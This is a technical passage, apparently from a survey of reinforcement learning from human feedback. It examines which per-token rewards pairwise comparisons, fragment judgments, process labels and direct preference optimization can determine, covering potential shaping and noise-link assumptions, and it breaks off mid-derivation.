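Researchers fitted step-by-step rewards to comparisons several years before anyone worked out which rewards such comparisons determine. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and marked the better clip. The researchers trained a neural network to assign a reward to every step, so that the sum of the rewards over each clip predicted the contractors' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The agent then learned to maximise this reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most tasks.

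Christiano and colleagues did not discount steps within a clip, though they thought it would also be reasonable to estimate the person's discounting. They shifted the fitted rewards to have a mean of zero, partly because the comparisons left the rewards' position "underdetermined". The two clips in a pair had the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step would raise both totals equally. That constant could matter a great deal for text, where responses can differ in length. If one response is 100 tokens longer than the other, an extra 0.01 per token raises its return by 1 more. Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine the constant, so we can't use them to learn whether a judge likes long answers.

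### Potential shaping

Skalse and colleagues worked out every change to the rewards that leaves a given kind of data unaffected. For comparisons of complete sequences, the main one is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with Φ equal to zero once the sequence has ended, and replace the reward by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s+a) − Φ(s).

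This works like a loan. The writer receives the potential of a prefix when she arrives there and repays it when she adds the next token. The discounting works out exactly, because she receives γ^t × γΦ(s+a) at one step and repays γ^(t+1) × Φ(s+a) at the next. Every potential along the response cancels except the one at the prompt:

R′(y) = R(y) − Φ(s₀).

Every response to the prompt therefore loses the same amount, and no comparison changes.

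Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.9) that if the judge has logistic noise of a known scale, comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward up to potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state. The only other ambiguity is in the rewards of steps that can never occur. The starting states must share a potential because the judge in their model also compares sequences with different starting states. A judge of language models usually compares two responses to one prompt, so the potential can differ between prompts, and we can't learn whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

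Replacing comparisons with exact scores would help very little. By their Theorem 3.7, knowing the return of every complete sequence still leaves the rewards undetermined, because they can be shaped by any potential that is zero in the starting states. In the toy example, the late and early splits assign the same returns, so a judge who told us that AA is worth 2 could not help us choose between them.

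### A proof for text

Skalse and colleagues assume that sequences are infinite and that γ is below one, so the discounted potential tends to zero. Text ends after finitely many tokens, and RLHF usually sets γ = 1, but we can prove the result for text directly with a shorter proof.

Suppose two reward tables, r and r′, imply the same difference in return between every pair of responses to a prompt. The returns under r′ must then exceed those under r by the same constant *c* for every response. Let δ(s, a) = r′(s, a) − r(s, a) be the change in each reward. For a prefix *s* with *t* tokens after the prompt, add up the discounted changes along the way:

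D(s) = δ(s₀, a₀) + γ δ(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(t−1) δ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

This gives a single number for each prefix because only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Now set

Φ(s) = [D(s) − c] / γ^t.

Adding a token *a* to *s* increases D by γ^t δ(s, a), so

γΦ(s+a) − Φ(s) = [D(s+a) − D(s)] / γ^t = δ(s, a).

The change from r to r′ is therefore potential shaping. The potential is zero at the end of every response, as required, because D equals *c* there. At the prompt it is −*c*. The proof works for any positive γ, including 1, and for responses of different lengths.

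So in the toy example, we can describe every table that fits the judge with three potentials. The table below lists them for the tables we have already seen, with the late split as the starting point and γ = 1.

| Reward table | Φ at the prompt | Φ after A | Φ after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late split | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early split | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Opening A worth −1, then 3 or 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B worth zero everywhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
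| A worth zero everywhere | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Log of the writer's token probabilities | 2.627 | 2.127 | 1.693 |

The potentials in the last row are the soft values of the prefixes, so the trivial reward from the econometric literature is a shaped version of the late split.

### Counting what is missing

If every response has exactly T tokens, with K possible tokens at each step, there are K + K² + … + K^T per-token rewards, one for each token at each prefix. Comparisons of the K^T complete responses determine the return of each relative to one chosen response, which gives K^T − 1 numbers. The comparisons leave the other K + … + K^(T−1) + 1 numbers undetermined, and these are the potentials of the unfinished prefixes, including the prompt.

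In the toy example, there are 6 rewards, and the comparisons determine 3 differences and leave 3 numbers free. With two tokens and ten steps, there are 2,046 rewards, 1,023 determined differences and 1,023 free numbers.

In general, the comparisons leave exactly one number in every K undetermined. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is a tiny fraction, but it prevents the comparisons from determining any individual reward, because the potential of a prefix affects the reward for the token that leads to it and the rewards for all the tokens that could follow.

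Comparisons of complete responses usually do not determine the difference in reward between two tokens at the same prefix either. Shaping changes r(s, a) − r(s, b) by γ[Φ(s+a) − Φ(s+b)], which has to be zero only if both tokens end the text. In the toy example, the second token always ends the text, which is why we could recover how much better a second A is than a B. Ordinary text has only one end-of-text token, so comparisons can determine this difference only when the response has reached a length limit. They do determine the difference in return between any two complete continuations of a prefix.

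### Comparing fragments

Comparisons of fragments can reveal much more. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if a judge with the same logistic noise compares arbitrary fragments of sequences, the comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, so the log-odds of preferring the step equal its reward. In the toy example, the judge would be indifferent between an opening A and an empty fragment if the rewards followed the late split, but would prefer the A at odds of about 7.4 to 1 if they followed the early split.

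This question would be hard for a person to interpret, since few people have an opinion on whether writing "The" is better than writing nothing. We could avoid the empty fragment by asking the judge to compare AA with its first token, since the difference between their returns is the reward for the second A. But the judge would still have to rate an unfinished text by the rewards accumulated so far, ignoring how it might continue.

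A judge who took those prospects into account would add something like a potential to the value of each fragment. We would then recover a shaped reward exactly and could mistake it for the original one. This may have happened in the experiments with clips. Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback sometimes trained an agent better than the task's true reward did, and suggested that the feedback might be "better-shaped". If contractors gave credit for progress towards a goal, the network learned to reward it, even where the task gave no reward until the agent reached the goal.

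The theorem also allows fragments of every length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length, but for text we can work out the case where every fragment has exactly *k* tokens and γ = 1. Two reward tables then imply the same comparisons if the changes from one table to the other add up to the same constant along every fragment. We can freely choose that constant and the changes for the first k − 1 tokens of the text. These choices determine every later change, because the total must stay the same when we drop a fragment's first token and add one at the end. That leaves 1 + K + … + K^(k−1) free numbers, however long the text is.

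For a text of three steps with two possible tokens, which has 14 rewards, the counts are as follows.

| What the judge provides | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of complete responses | 7 |
| Exact scores for complete responses | 6 |
| Comparisons of two-token fragments | 3 |
| Comparisons of single tokens | 1 |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length | 0 |

With two-token fragments, we could add 1 to the reward for every odd-numbered token and subtract 1 from the reward for every even-numbered one without changing any fragment's total. In an Atari game, the same screen can appear at many different times, so a reward that depends only on the screen usually can't alternate this way. Comparisons then leave mainly a constant added to every reward undetermined. In text, single-token comparisons would also leave only that constant undetermined, but the judge would have to read the prefix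 for context and then exclude it from the verdict, which may be difficult.

### Watching the writer as well

If we could also watch the judge write, one token at a time, her choices would determine her rewards only up to potential shaping, as we saw with the econometric model. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result (Theorem 3.3) for any soft-optimal writer, one who follows the softmax of Q(s, a).

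We can see why by working backwards from the end of the text. Suppose that shaping lowers the soft value of each later prefix by its potential. The new value of adding token *a* is then

r(s, a) + γΦ(s+a) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s+a) − Φ(s+a)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The value of every token at *s* falls by Φ(s), so her choice probabilities stay the same. V(s) falls by Φ(s) too, so the same argument applies one step earlier. Conversely, if two tables give the same choice probabilities, their token values at each prefix can differ only by the potential, which is the same for every token at that prefix.

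In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with an earlier analysis of rewards that depend only on the state and the action, as they do in text. Skalse and colleagues point out that, for such rewards, softmax choices and noisy comparisons of sequences leave the same ambiguity. The writer supplies K − 1 log-odds at each unfinished prefix, for a total of K^T − 1 over the whole tree, and the judge supplies the same number.

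If we already have the writer's token probabilities, asking her to compare complete responses doesn't help us determine how reward is split between earlier and later tokens. We know from the route-choice models that when γ = 1, we can calculate the comparison probabilities from the token probabilities, and vice versa. The same is true for any other known γ, because both kinds of data are consistent with exactly the same reward tables.

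If we did not know γ, both records together could help us find it. In the toy example, the writer's log-odds of a second A equal the difference between the rewards for A and B at that point. When she judges AA against AB, her log-odds for AA equal γ times that difference. Dividing her judging log-odds by her writing log-odds therefore gives γ, provided she is equally noisy in both roles. If she judged twice as noisily as she wrote, our estimate of γ would be half its true value.

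*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result about the writer to infinitely many states and actions, such as a robot's positions and motor forces. Its sequences are finite and undiscounted, which also makes the setting closer to text. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes that affect behaviour with probability zero. For example, a robot that can apply any force within a range has zero probability of choosing any given exact value, so changing the reward for that value would have no visible effect.

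They also show how this ambiguity affects estimation. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error the analyst minimises does not change in the directions that the behaviour leaves undetermined. If we treat the six toy rewards as six weights, there are three such directions, one for each potential. When there are no such directions, the squared error in the weights is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, but here more demonstrations would not help determine the three potentials.

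### How noise reveals the size of a difference

All these results about the judge assume that we know the distribution of the noise, just as Magnac and Thesmar had to assume the distribution of the preference shocks. Suppose the judge prefers *y* to *y′* with probability F(R(y) − R(y′)), where the link F is a known, strictly increasing function. We can then invert F to turn each probability into a difference in return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function, and its inverse gives the log-odds.

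The estimated gaps depend on the choice of F. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. If we applied that correction to the toy judge, who never answers at random, we would estimate that AA is ahead of AB by 2.49, when the true gap is 2, and ahead of BA by 1.13, when the true gap is 1.

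A judge with no noise reveals only the order of the responses, so raising the return of AA from 2 to 100 would not change any of the judge's answers. By Theorem 3.11, potential shaping and multiplying every reward by a positive number also leave the answers unchanged. Skalse and colleagues note that other changes can do the same, and the change to AA is an example.

Letting a noiseless judge compare fragments removes the potentials, but whether it also reveals the sizes of the rewards depends on which fragments tie. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 1 + γ. The judge is indifferent between taking the second action once and taking the first action twice in a row, and this tie determines the ratio between the two rewards. In their other example, the first step has a positive reward and every later step has a reward of zero, so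 any positive value for that first reward fits the judge's answers equally well. Theorem 3.10 shows that these are the two extremes.

Gambles are a more reliable way to learn relative sizes from a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose the toy judge must choose between BA for certain and a gamble that gives AA with probability *p* and AB otherwise. If the judge cares about expected return, it is indifferent when *p* is one half. If AA were worth 100, the judge would be indifferent when *p* was 1%. Theorem 3.12 shows that such comparisons determine the rewards up to potential shaping and a choice of unit.

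But the judge has to choose before it knows how the gamble turned out. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses gambles between responses, but in its model a random draw can reveal one of the two responses to the judge. The probability of choosing the gamble is then a weighted average of the probabilities of choosing each response. We could calculate it from ordinary comparisons, so asking about such gambles would add no information.

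### When the noise distribution is unknown

We may be able to learn the relative sizes of the gaps even if we don't know F, as long as F is the same for every pair. The toy judge prefers AA to BA exactly as often as it prefers BA to AB, so these two gaps must be equal whatever F is, and the gap between AA and AB is twice as large as either. We then know everything about the returns that we could learn from comparisons, except the unit of measurement.

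This was partly luck. If BA and BB were each worth 1.2, the two gaps would be 0.8 and 1.2, and we could tell only that the second was larger. To find out how much larger, we would need other responses with values in between, so that we could divide both gaps into smaller steps of equal size.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, makes this idea precise. If two sets of returns fit the same comparisons with different links, then the gaps in one set must be an increasing function *m* of the gaps in the other. Gaps also add up: the gap between the first and third of three responses is the sum of the gaps between neighbours. So whenever the data include three responses with neighbouring gaps of *u* and *v*,

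m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If the data are rich enough for this to hold for every *u* and every small *v*, then *m* can only multiply every gap by the same constant. The comparisons therefore determine the returns up to a unit of measurement and a separate constant for each prompt. The responses that fill in the gaps may belong to different prompts, so we have to assume the judge is equally noisy on all of them. That assumption might be wrong if some prompts are much harder to judge than others.

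The missing unit is not a problem for Kallus, because he wants to train a model, not measure rewards. The developer sets the scale by deciding how far the trained model may move from the starting model. For someone who wants per-token rewards, however, the unit is undetermined, in addition to the potentials.

Assuming the wrong link can be more damaging. In a simulation, Kallus generated the judge's answers from the average of two steep logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. At the largest shift he tried, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 56% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it a 94% chance. The log-odds are 0.24 and 2.76, so an analyst who assumed Bradley–Terry would think the second gap was more than eleven times the first.

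Direct preference optimization, which uses the logistic link, did well in this simulation when there was no shift but got worse as the shift grew. A method that estimated the link from the data did best throughout. Kallus saw a similar pattern when he trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts. But he repeated that experiment only four times, and the preferences came from a reward model with artificial noise, not from people.

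A wrong link can also distort the test for noise that depends on a shared prefix. With the simulated noise just described, the ratio in that test is (0.24 + 0.24)/2.76 = 0.17, although the noise is the same for every pair. The toy example has only two opening tokens, so we can't tell a wrong link from noise that depends on a shared prefix. With a third opening token, we could repeat the test on three responses that all begin differently. Noise that depends only on a shared prefix would then give a ratio of one, while the wrong link generally would not.

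A compromise is to assume a flexible family of noise distributions and estimate which member fits. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) takes this approach in simulations where a person's answers have logistic noise. The learner assumes only that the noise is some mixture of three normal distributions, and it estimates the mixture together with the weights that the person places on different features. This family contains close approximations to the logistic curve, so the simulations do not show what would happen if the true noise lay far outside the family.

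We could also let the noise vary between pairs and assume only that the judge prefers the better response more than half the time. A judge who is less noisy about responses with a shared beginning would fit this assumption. But Kallus shows that we then learn only which response in each pair has the higher return, as with a noiseless judge. For anything much more complicated than a weighted sum of features, that is generally too little to recover the relative sizes of the gaps in return, though a model trained to rank most pairs correctly might still be useful to a developer.

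Zhou and colleagues prove that, within a broad framework, any valid choice of training loss and reward formula is compatible with any of the models of human choice they consider, so we can't defend the logistic link by pointing out that models train well with it. A developer can use the logistic loss without believing that people's errors are logistic. But anyone who interprets the fitted log-odds as differences in return needs that belief, and should at least check whether the judge's log-odds add up across sets of three responses.

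## Assumptions and extra data that fix step rewards, from 2021

Even if we know exactly how noisy a judge is, comparisons of complete responses leave one number undetermined for every unfinished prefix. We can determine these numbers only by assuming something about the rewards or by collecting another kind of data.

### Rewards built from shared features

The table of token rewards is large because it allows a token to have a new reward after every prefix. We could instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features that turn up after many prefixes, such as whether a token repeats the one before it:

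r(s, a) = θ₁ φ₁(s, a) + θ₂ φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a)

With γ = 1, a response's return is the same weighted sum of its feature totals, so the log-odds for each pair give one linear equation in the weights θ. The equations have a single solution if the matrix of differences in feature totals between the compared responses has rank *d*.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with *d* weights and *n* comparisons, the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). But their measure of error ignores any direction in which the compared responses never differ, so the guarantee holds even when the data don't determine all the weights. To get a unique answer, they also assume that the weights sum to zero. This is enough if each response has its own weight and the comparisons link all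 the responses, because then only the overall level is missing. It isn't enough for token rewards, because if we treat the six toy rewards as six weights, three numbers are free and the condition removes only one.

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) had already used differences in expected feature totals to bound the losses of a learner that chooses what to compare as it goes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a learner ask about pairs whose difference earlier comparisons covered poorly. This is good advice, but some differences may never occur. Suppose one feature marks an opening bracket and another marks a closing bracket. If every response closes the brackets it opens, the two totals are always equal, and the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. Moving reward from the closing bracket to the opening one is potential shaping, with a potential that depends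 on the number of brackets still open. In general, comparisons of all the responses determine the weights only if no weighted combination of the features is a shaping term.

In the toy example, the simplest assumption is that the second token's reward doesn't depend on the first token. The reward difference between A and B as the second token would then be the same after either first token, so AA − AB would equal BA − BB. These differences are 2 and 0, so the data contradict the assumption. Thirty comparisons of each pair would be enough to detect the gap between them at about three standard errors.

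If the returns had passed this test, we could have used the assumption to compare the openings. Suppose BA were worth 2.5 and BB 0.5, so that both differences were 2. We would then conclude that opening with B is worth 0.5 more than opening with A. But the judge would give the same verdicts if the openings were equally good and both second tokens were worth 0.5 more after a B. So the test can reject the assumption but can't confirm it.

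Other features do fit the original toy data. The table below shows three pairs. Each pair satisfies the rank condition, so its weights are unique, and each reproduces all six of the judge's probabilities.

| Features | Weights | Opening A minus opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening A; A after A | −1; 2 | −1 |
| A after A; any token after an opening B | 2; 1 | 0 |
| Opening A; B after A | 1; −2 | 1 |

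So whether A is a good opening depends on which features we choose, and the comparisons give us no reason to prefer one pair over another.

*Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Chou, Ridder and Shi, 2025) assumes that utility in step-by-step choices is linear in observed variables, with weights that may change over time. It shows that the weights solve a system of linear equations, and an analyst can check from the data whether the solution is unique. The analyst has to fix one option's weights only in the first period, instead of setting its utility to zero in every state, as economists often do without much justification. The analyst also needs either data from the final period or an assumption about the form of the value at the last observed date. The method still depends on the linear form being right.

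### What a neural network adds

Developers rarely write features by hand. Zhu and colleagues note that the features usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They keep the features fixed to simplify the theory, but in practice training often changes them too. A network that uses the same parameters for many prefixes will tend to give similar tokens similar rewards, but this does not necessarily solve the identification problem.

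We can fit the toy example with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small steps to improve the fit. If the only parameters are the six rewards, all starting at zero, both openings end up worth 0, and a second token is worth 1 or −1 after an opening A and 0 after an opening B. If we add one shared parameter that raises the reward for A wherever it occurs, the same process ends with an opening A worth 0.29 and an opening B worth 0.14.

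Both models reproduce the judge's probabilities exactly, and more comparisons would not change either model's answer. The shared parameter might bring us closer to the truth if A has some value of its own in every position. But we would need to know that already, because a model without the shared parameter fits the comparisons equally well.

### Responses of different lengths

A constant reward of *c* per token makes response length a feature with weight *c*. Comparing responses of different lengths can reveal this constant, which cancels out when the clips being compared are equally long. If two answers match on every other feature, but one is 20 tokens longer and the judge prefers it with log-odds of 0.4, then *c* is 0.4/20 = 0.02 per token.

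The level matters because changing it can reverse which behavior earns the most reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. If we add 2 to every reward, the agent gains 1 per step and earns the most by never reaching the goal. A language model with a positive reward for every token would similarly earn more by never ending its response.

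However, an estimate of *c* includes everything the judge likes or dislikes about length. A judge may prefer long answers because they look thorough, even if the extra words add nothing. If this adds a bonus of *b* per token, we can estimate only the sum of *b* and the value of an ordinary token. We could separate them by assuming that they change differently with length, for example that the bonus stops growing after 300 tokens, but then the estimates depend on that assumption. Length can also be confounded with content. If the longer answers in the data always contain proportionally more facts, we need some padded answers with the same facts to separate the effect of length from the effect of facts.

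Comparing responses of unequal length is much less useful when every token can have its own reward after every prefix. It rules out adding the same constant to every token's reward, but we can still move reward from one token to another within a response.

The lengths would determine every token's reward under the doubtful assumption, discussed earlier, that the end-of-text token has zero reward after every prefix. A token's reward would then be the return of a response that stops just after it minus the return of the same response stopped just before it. But a judge's dislike of unfinished sentences would distort the result. Suppose the judge assigns −3 to a response that stops at "The capital of France is" and 2 to one that continues with "Paris". We would give "Paris" a reward of 5, but much of that would be for finishing the sentence, which any plausible city would also do.

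### Judging unfinished text

We can show a judge unfinished text and say that it is unfinished, instead of relying on responses that happen to stop early. As with the fragments discussed earlier, what we learn depends on whether the judge also considers how the text is likely to continue.

Knox and colleagues compare two models of such judgments. Under the partial-return model, which most earlier work assumed, the log-odds are the difference between the rewards that two fragments have already collected. Under their own model, the judge prefers the fragment with less regret, which for text and γ = 1 is

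regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the fragment + V*(end)].

Here V* is the best total that a writer could still obtain from a prefix. Unlike the soft value V, it includes no preference shocks. Regret is zero if every step was the best available and positive otherwise. Two clips of a car near a brick wall illustrate the difference between regret and partial return. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet, while in the other it escapes with a scrape. The partial-return model ranks the first clip higher because the clip ends before the crash can lower the return. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

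For complete responses to the same prompt, the two models make identical predictions, because V* is the same at the start and zero at the end. So we can't determine which model is right from ordinary preference data for language models. Their predictions differ when we compare unfinished text, as the toy example shows.

| Text so far | Rewards so far, late split | Rewards so far, early split | Regret, either split |
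|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AA | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BA or BB | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A partial-return judge who compares A with B is indifferent under the late split but favours A under the early split. A regret judge favours A by the same amount under both, because shaping changes the rewards in a fragment and the value of its final prefix by offsetting amounts. We therefore cannot learn which split is correct from a regret judge's comparisons, however many we collect.

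This is consistent with the main theoretical result of Knox and colleagues, which is that the regret model is identifiable and the partial-return model generally is not. They call a model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of fragments of a given length determine the best behaviour, which is a weaker requirement than determining the reward. Their proof uses the fact that a fragment has zero regret exactly when all its steps are optimal. Such a fragment is at least as likely to be chosen as any fragment it is compared with, so we can work out from the judge's choices which steps are optimal. This works even if the judge makes no errors, and even if we don't know the discount factor.

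They show that the partial-return model can fail this weaker test in three ways. First, a judge without noise may not reveal the relative sizes of rewards. In their example, a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Second, fragments of equal length don't reveal a constant added to every reward. Third, fragments of one step don't reveal γ. These are problems with the data as much as with the model. As Skalse and colleagues' results on fragments showed, a partial-return judge with known logistic noise does determine every reward if γ is known and the fragments have all lengths.

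### Which model people follow

Knox and colleagues tested the models on preferences from people recruited online. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and each move usually cost a dollar or two. They then compared pairs of short clips of the van. After excluding participants who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

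The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The difference is real but small, and neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same gap in rewards so far, people also tended to favour the van that had improved its position more, which is more direct evidence that people care about prospects.

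The experiment may favour the regret model, because the participants had practised the task and knew its goal and prices. A judge who reads half an essay has to imagine the best possible ending, which is much harder. The judge might imagine a likely ending instead, and the answer would then depend on who would write it. On the late split, the toy prefix A has prospects of 2 if a perfect writer continues, 1.76 if our toy writer does, and 1 if someone chooses the second token at random. The prospects after B are 1 in every case, so the advantage of opening with A could be 1, 0.76 or 0.

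*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the partial-return model may have worked well in practice. If people judge by regret but we fit partial returns, we recover the optimal advantage of each step, which is zero for the best step and negative for any other. In the toy example, opening with B gets −1, a B after an opening A gets −2 and every other token gets 0. These values are a shaped version of the true reward, so they lead to the same best response. They do so for any discount factor, because a writer who always picks a token worth 0 cannot do better by planning ahead. The mistake may therefore be harmless if the goal is a good model, but the fitted values are advantages, so even precise ones don't measure how much the judge valued each token.

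Estimated advantages are less harmless, because comparing fragments of equal length leaves their level undetermined. In simulations on small grids, Knox and colleagues found that this could make an agent avoid the end of a task when it could earn positive reward by going in circles, or seek the end when it could earn only negative reward by continuing. Including fragments that continue after the end, with zero reward for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The wrong level could also make a language model write for too long or stop too soon, even though text can't return to an earlier prefix.

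They also apply the idea to chatbots and suggest that the usual scoring function is really an advantage. Their suggestion concerns whole replies within a conversation, and they take no position on whether to treat each token of a reply as a separate decision.

It may be possible to influence which kind of judgment people give. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a 2025 follow-up to the work on regret, reports experiments that tried to bring people's preferences closer to a chosen model, including by training them. It also found that adding pairs of clips that help determine the level of the reward made near-optimal behaviour more common. If people can learn to ignore how a text might continue, we could ask them to score only the text so far, and their judgments of fragments would then reveal token rewards. To check that they were doing this, we could give two groups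 the same prefix and tell each group that a different writer will continue it. What people are told about the writer should not affect their scores if they are judging only the prefix.

### When a person chooses every step

Like economists, we could also observe a person who makes every decision. Li and colleagues apply the economists' model to human feedback and train a policy on the rewards they recover. In their model, the person anticipates future rewards but, unlike our toy writer, does not count future preference shocks as part of their value.

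Their assumption that some action has a total value of zero in every state is stronger than it looks, because they also assume that no reward is negative. It follows that, for a person who cares about the future, nothing after this action can earn any reward. An end-of-text token would satisfy the zero-value assumption if stopping had the same value after every prefix, which we have seen is doubtful.

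A false zero-value assumption can change which behaviour looks best when the person discounts the future and the trained policy does not, which Li and colleagues' model allows. They say that the assumption doesn't affect their later analysis, which is true in the sense that it rules out no choice probabilities. Suppose the toy writer has γ = 0.4 and ignores future shocks, either token is worth 3 after an opening B, and the other rewards are those of the late split. Then BA and BB are the best responses, with undiscounted returns of 3, and AA has a return of 2. An analyst who knows γ but sets the value of B to zero everywhere would recover a return of 0.8 for AA and 0 for BA and BB, and a model trained on those rewards would write AA.

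Their guarantee therefore requires the zero-value assumption to be true. The features must also be known, and both the rewards and the expected value of the next state must be linear in them. The person's choices must cover the best behaviour reasonably well, but need not cover everything else. Under these conditions, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of observed sequences.

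The bound also contains a factor of e^H, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 22,000 for ten steps and more than 10⁴³ for a hundred. It arises because each step can earn up to 1, so two options can differ in value by almost H. When the difference is that large, the person would almost never choose the worse option, and we would need an enormous number of observations to learn how much worse it is. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this factor. It might be much smaller for text if the total reward stayed within a narrow range regardless of the response's length.

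### Labels on individual steps

Asking about each step seems to be the most direct way to fix step rewards. Researchers call this process supervision, in contrast to outcome supervision, which scores only the finished work. A step is usually a line of a mathematical solution, not a single token. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the common ways to label steps. One is to mark each step right or wrong and place that mark on the step's last token. Another, Math-Shepherd, has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and estimates the label from how often the final answer is correct.

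The first kind of label measures whether a step is valid, but a valid step may still be pointless. Suppose someone marks the second token of AB as an error and every other step in the toy example as valid. AA, BA and BB then have identical marks, although the judge prefers AA to the other two. Turning such marks into rewards would require assuming that the judge's return is a weighted sum of them, which is false in this example.

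Labels of the second kind estimate the chance that a solution will succeed from a given step, which depends on the model that finishes it. They are also noisy. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* used eight continuations per step, so if half succeed, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

How we use these estimates also matters. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding each step by its total expected value can lead to the wrong behaviour. In the toy example, suppose the model that finishes each response always writes B as the second token. Its expected return is 0 after an opening A and 1 after an opening B. If we use these values as rewards for the openings and add the rewards for the second tokens, AA, BA and BB all total 2, because we count the later reward twice after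 an opening B. If BA and BB were worth even slightly more than 1, they would score higher than AA.

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step's advantage, under any model, avoids this problem. The advantage is the change in expected return that a step causes. These changes add up to the response's return minus a constant, so the best response stays the same. But different models give different advantages for the same step, and each set is a shaped version of the reward. The labels are therefore safe for training under these conditions, but they don't measure what a step was worth to the judge.

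### Do we need step labels?

Jia and colleagues show that learning a good policy from total scores (outcome supervision) needs at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps more data than learning it from true step rewards. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the observed totals. They extend the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons, where the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible returns.

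The result is about a policy's expected total reward. Errors in individual steps can cancel in that total, so the fitted step rewards may still be wrong. For example, if the late split is true and we fit the early split, every policy has exactly the right expected total reward, although all six step rewards are wrong.

The result is also less encouraging for text than for tasks such as moving a robot around a room. It requires the data to include every relevant combination of state and action often enough. When many paths lead to the same state, as they do for the robot, this is much easier than including every complete path. In text, the state is a prefix that contains its whole history, so only one path leads to it. If the model that supplied the data writes the best response once in a million attempts, it also reaches that response's last token only once in a million attempts. Jia and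 colleagues acknowledge that, for language models, covering states and actions means covering whole responses.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies whether a particular step was valid, rather than whether a policy is good. The learner can read every step but sees only whether the final result was correct, so it can test a step only through the step's effect on the distribution of results. The paper proves lower bounds on the amount of data needed in terms of this effect. Suppose a solution succeeds 50% of the time when some step is right and 49% of the time when it is wrong. We would need about 20,000 solutions of each kind to detect the difference at two standard errors, even if we already knew which solutions had the step right. Labelling the step directly would take far less work. The paper also considers labelling every *k*th step, as a compromise when expert time is scarce.

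*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TIPS, a method meant to produce step labels without paying annotators. TIPS trains a model to reason about a solution, mark each step as valid or invalid, and then predict whether the whole solution is correct. Only the prediction affects the training reward. The idea is that a model has to check the steps to predict the outcome well, so training should improve its checking.

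This may well produce useful labels, but the outcomes alone don't determine them. A model that checked every step properly and then reversed all the step marks would earn the same reward. If the marks mean what we expect, it is because the model had already learned from other text what people mean by a valid step.

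## Direct preference optimization read token by token, from 2023

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons of complete responses, without any step labels. A developer can then calculate a number for every token from the model's probabilities. *From Reasoning to Agentic* concludes that any preference-trained model "already encodes credit assignment information", and that obtaining it may require no work beyond the training itself. But the comparisons leave one number undetermined for every unfinished prefix. In DPO, those numbers come from the developer's choice of the reference model, from which training starts, and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

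### Deriving DPO for whole responses

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual objective of RLHF. For a given prompt, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[R(y)] − β E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

where both averages are over the responses that π writes. The first term is the average return. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the reference model π_ref, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference.

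We can write down the best model exactly. Let

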